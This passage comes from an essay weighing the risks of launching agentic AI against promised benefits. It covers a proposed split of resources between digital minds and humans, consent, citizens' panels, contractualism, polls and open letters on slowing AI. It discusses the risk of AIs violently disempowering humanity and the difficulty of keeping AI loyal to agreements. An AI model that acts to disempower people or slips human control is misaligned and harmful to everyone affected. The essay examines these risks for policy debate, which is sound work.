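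Shulman and Bostrom propose a compromise in which digital minds get 99.99 per cent of all resources and humans get 0.01 per cent. A total utilitarian would consider this about 99.99 per cent as good as giving the digital minds everything. An ordinary person might consider it more than 90 per cent as good as giving humans everything, because the total would be so large. Nesov estimates that a civilisation from Earth could reach about 4 billion galaxies, and 0.01 per cent of those is 400,000. Someone unsure which moral view is right could therefore accept the compromise and lose very little under either view. It would also give both sides less reason to fight.

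People would need a way to keep their 0.01 per cent once AIs vastly outnumbered them. Shulman and Bostrom suggest creating a large majority of happy digital minds that want to uphold the arrangement and would design their successors to want the same. They compare this to the expensive protection societies already give old people, white rhinos and the British royal family. But if developers could reliably build minds that stayed loyal to such an agreement for ever, they would have solved much of the alignment problem, and Barnett intends his claim to hold even if they haven't.

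The human share of output would also have to shrink slowly enough for growth to make up for it. By the break-even rule, 0.01 per cent of output would match today's average human income only after output had grown ten-thousandfold, which would take about 97 years at 10 per cent a year. If the human share fell that low when output had grown only fortyfold, humans would live on 0.4 per cent of today's average income.

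## Who may make this choice for everyone?

Barnett can decide for himself that a comfortable retirement would make agentic AI worthwhile, but if a company builds it, everyone bears the risk, including people who would have refused. The heart patient in Bostrom's comparison, by contrast, risks only his own life when he agrees to surgery.

### Can a society consent?

In June 2025, Ryan Greenblatt, who works on AI control, wrote in the discussion under *Consider granting AIs freedom* that he thought AI development was exposing people to a large risk of violent disempowerment without their agreement. A substantial risk could be acceptable, he wrote, if people broadly consented to it in exchange for the possible benefits, but he doubted that they had. He was also worried about the consent of AIs themselves.

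Barnett replied that an individual can consent to specific circumstances, but that consent makes less sense for a whole society. He asked whether society had ever consented to farming or the Industrial Revolution. In his view, collective consent to such changes is neither meaningful nor achievable in practice, so we should weigh their costs and benefits instead.

Past changes went ahead without people's consent, but that does not show that people had no right to be asked. In another post, Barnett remarks that farming would have felt like an existential risk to a tribe of hunter-gatherers. They would often have been right that it threatened their way of life. But farming spread over thousands of years through countless separate decisions, so nobody could have put it to a vote, and no early farmer's decision could have killed everyone on Earth. Today a few companies build the most capable AI,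 many of their leaders warn of its dangers, and governments could stop these companies.

Barnett is right that a society can't consent if consent means that every person agrees. But societies often settle for a decision that the losers have reason to accept because they had a fair say. In 1978, Austrians voted narrowly in a referendum against switching on a finished nuclear power station at Zwentendorf, and the losing side had at least been able to vote. Agentic AI is a harder case because Austrians can't vote on a system that a company builds in California.

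Barnett had also set a high standard for arguments like his own. Two days before his reply to Greenblatt, he criticised Shlegeris for being willing to risk enslaving AIs for the sake of the long-term future. Barnett wrote that ordinary moral principles exist to stop people from justifying immense harms by speculative benefits, and that only strong empirical evidence could justify an exception. A comfortable retirement is a speculative benefit too. Barnett could answer that economic growth's long record of improving people's lives is better evidence than anyone has about the distant future, but that record comes from economies that needed people to work.

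### Would a panel of 100 people settle it?

Greenblatt then asked Barnett to imagine 100 people chosen at random from everyone who speaks and reads English. After several months of reading and talking to experts, they would decide how much risk of violent disempowerment to accept for faster AI, and whether speeding up AI worldwide was a good idea at all. Greenblatt asked whether Barnett would change his mind if the group strongly disagreed with him. Greenblatt suspected he would not, because Barnett seemed to rely on his own best guess about people's revealed preferences, meaning the preferences their choices imply.

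Barnett predicted that the panel would let AI development continue at about its current rate, or slightly slower, with more regulation of problems such as job losses and harm to children. He expected the panel to defer largely to experts, most of whom took this view. He also expected a significant minority to want to stay ahead of China. He doubted that even a vote for a pause would meaningfully change his mind, but said it would depend on the details.

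One of his reasons was that people think about policy and morality differently from how they think about their own lives, so the panel would not reveal the personal preferences he cares about. The organisers could partly solve this by asking each member in private what risk she would accept for herself, before asking what governments should do. Everyday choices are a poor substitute, because someone who takes a dangerous job for higher pay accepts a small risk to herself, and we can infer little from that about what chance of everyone dying she would accept.

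Barnett also thought that several months was too short for most people to understand the subject. He wrote that we trust people with PhDs to design vaccine policy, rather than people who have read about vaccines online for a few months. But even after experts judge a vaccine safe, doctors normally ask for a patient's consent before giving it. Experts are the right people to estimate how likely AIs are to turn violent, but a PhD doesn't qualify them to decide for other people whether comfort is worth that risk.

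If a panel of 100 split 55 to 45, most of the population could easily hold the opposite view. A panel of English speakers would also leave out most of the world. Existing citizens' panels have considered different questions. In 2024, for example, Belgium brought together about 60 randomly chosen people to discuss AI in Europe, a much broader subject than the risk Greenblatt had in mind.

### When one person gains and another loses

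Even a perfectly informed panel might not agree, because the same launch can be good for one member and bad for another. Call the old woman from the earlier risk calculations Dora (ill, with ten years left at a quality of 0.6) and the young man Emil (healthy and financially secure, with 60 years left at 0.9). Success would again give both ten extra years and full quality of life. Suppose that launching agentic AI now has a 30 per cent chance of killing everyone, and that ten years of safety research would halve this risk. Their expected quality-adjusted years are:

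| | Never launch | Launch now | Launch in ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dora | 6 | 14 | 6 |
| Emil | 54 | 49 | 60 |
| Total | 60 | 63 | 66 |

If the only options are launching now and never launching, Dora gains 8 years from a launch and Emil loses 5, so they can rationally disagree about whether to launch even if they agree on every fact.

Someone who adds up expected benefits would launch, because the total rises by 3 years. In a larger population, the answer depends on how many people are like Dora. If 45 people out of 100 are like her and 55 are like Emil, launching adds 85 years in total, but a majority would vote against it. If only 30 are like Dora, launching reduces the total by 110 years.

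The winners from a launch would find it difficult to compensate the losers, though defenders of cost-benefit analysis often say that winners could do this. If the launch fails, nobody will be alive to receive compensation. Emil would accept a launch only if success gave him at least 77 quality-adjusted years instead of 70, and money can't buy him those years unless it buys better medicine.

Contractualists object to adding up benefits in this way. In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), the philosopher T. M. Scanlon argued that we should act on principles that nobody could reasonably reject. To find them, we compare one person's complaint with another's, not with the combined complaints of many people. In his best-known example, equipment has fallen on a technician at a television station and is giving him painful electric shocks. His colleagues can free him only by interrupting the broadcast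 of a World Cup match. Scanlon argued that they should free him however many millions are watching, because no single viewer would suffer nearly as much from the interruption as he would from waiting.

This doesn't automatically give Emil a veto. If we compare what people can expect before the launch, Dora has the stronger complaint, because she expects to lose 8 years if nobody launches and he expects to lose only 5 if somebody does. She is also much worse off to begin with. But Emil has the stronger complaint if we compare what people may actually suffer. He loses 54 years if a launch fails, while nobody loses more from a decision not to launch than the 16 years he would have gained from a success.

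Contractualists disagree about which comparison to use. Considering only the worst result seems too strict, because it would forbid even the small risks that drivers impose on strangers. But a test based only on expected results seems too lenient if it permits a 30 per cent chance of killing everyone.

The case is easier if waiting is an option. If we launch now rather than wait, Emil loses 11 expected years and Dora gains 8. He therefore has the stronger complaint on either comparison, and waiting gives the highest total. Dora would still die without her retirement, so she could fairly ask for whatever treatment people can develop without agentic AI in the meantime.

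Contractualism is most demanding when someone bears the risk but gets no retirement. Chanda, for example, could lose her wage and receive little or nothing in return. If we simply add up gains and losses, large gains to people like Anna could outweigh her loss. A contractualist would say that Chanda can reasonably reject this arrangement, especially if a small part of those gains would support her. Her income would have to be secure before the launch, since she would face the danger immediately and might never receive what others had promised her.

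### What do people say they want?

Most Americans have favoured caution on AI in polls since at least 2023. That year the AI Policy Institute, a think tank, commissioned the surveys reported in two Vox articles, *What normal Americans — not AI companies — want for AI* and *AI that’s smarter than humans?*. Similar majorities appear in The Daily Beast's *Americans Want Companies to Pump the Brakes on AI* (2025), the Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) and the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026).

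| Poll | What people chose |
|---|---|
| AI Policy Institute and YouGov, 2023 (1,001 people) | 72% slow AI development down, 8% speed it up |
| AI Policy Institute and YouGov, September 2023 (1,118 people) | 63% use regulation to actively prevent superintelligence |
| Axios and Harris, 2025 | 77% get AI right even if progress is slower, 23% move fast despite mistakes |
| Future of Life Institute, September to October 2025 (2,000 people) | 64% no superhuman AI until it is proven safe and controllable, or none ever; 5% develop it as quickly as possible |
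| Associated Press and NORC, September 2026 | 64% AI is developing too fast, 27% about right, 8% too slow |

Some of these questions make caution easy to choose, since few people would say they want mistakes or unproven safety. The Future of Life Institute also campaigns for restrictions on AI. Fortune (2025) quotes the institute's president, Max Tegmark, as saying that 95 per cent of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence. He could reach that figure only by counting as opponents everyone who did not choose the fastest option.

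The Associated Press question is fairer because people could answer that the pace was about right. Almost two thirds still chose "too fast", which is good evidence that Americans have not broadly consented to the present pace. About 8 in 10 also thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. Barnett's retirees would give up much of that control, though people answered the question without being offered wealth or a longer life in return.

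Barnett's prediction about the panel also has some support. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that very few of the 2,051 American adults surveyed in September 2026 wanted to stop AI completely. Most hoped for medical and scientific breakthroughs and thought the United States must develop AI faster than China, but they also wanted development to slow down.

If people judged AI mainly by expected years of life, young people like Emil would be more cautious than old people like Dora. The evidence is mixed. *Poll Finds 64 Percent Of Americans Say AI Is Developing Too Fast* (Pointer, 2026) reports that 70 per cent of people under 30 and 60 per cent of those aged 60 and over thought so in the Associated Press poll. In the Harris poll, 91 per cent of baby boomers and 74 per cent of Generation Z preferred slower progress. CBS News found that views did not closely follow age, but that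 people who expected AI to take jobs were more pessimistic about it in other ways.

None of these polls asked what risk of death or disempowerment people would accept for a secure income without work. They also surveyed only Americans, who are about 4 per cent of the world's population. Polls can show that most people don't support a policy, but even a large majority in favour would not mean that Emil had consented. Most respondents also had not spent months studying the question. In the Future of Life Institute's survey, people who knew more about AI tended to see both its benefits and its dangers, and wanted tighter safeguards. This suggests that a well-briefed panel would be cautious too, but the evidence is weak because people who choose to learn about AI may differ from everyone else.

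### Who has asked for a brake?

In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute published a statement whose signers wanted to ban the development of superintelligence until there was both broad scientific agreement that it could be done safely and "strong public buy-in". The AI Safety Newsletter counted more than 50,000 signatories, including five Nobel laureates and public figures from the left and right. Anthony Aguirre, the institute's executive director, complained in its press release that nobody developing these systems had asked humanity whether this was acceptable.

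The demand for public support resembles Greenblatt's condition, but the signers did not say whose support they meant or how much would be enough. Dean Ball and other critics pointed out that the signers had not explained how a ban would work either. Scott Alexander and others replied that agreeing on an aim can motivate people to work out the details. A ban on superintelligence would still allow less capable agents.

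On 28 July 2026, 1,134 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. The letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools needed to control the pace of automated AI development. Like Bengio, the signers say that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone. They include Anthropic's Dario Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

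The letter's signers asked for the ability to slow down, not for an immediate pause. The blogger thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, praised this wording because people could sign without agreeing on how great the danger was or whether it was time to act. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* describes one signer, Danny Sawyer of Google, who thought deliberate pacing might do more harm than good but preferred a planned approach to a panicked one. The letter is therefore strong evidence that many insiders want this ability, but weak evidence about when they would use it. The signers also have their employers' interests to consider. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said his company had helped shape the letter's language.

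In 2023, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark thought the first of the two YouGov polls showed a gap between elite and popular opinion. Three years later he signed the letter. The gap seems to have narrowed mainly because insiders became more cautious, since most Americans already wanted AI development to slow down. This weakens the prediction Barnett made in June 2025, which relied on most experts favouring roughly the current pace. A panel that deferred to experts in late 2026 would find many of them asking for a way to slow down.

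The US government has not given them one. President Trump opposes slowing down because he fears China would gain an advantage, and Pointer reports that none of the bills before Congress are likely to advance soon. In the Associated Press poll, 39 per cent of Americans trusted neither party to handle AI better. An international agreement could give people in other countries some say through their governments, but Chanda's government might not take part in the negotiations.
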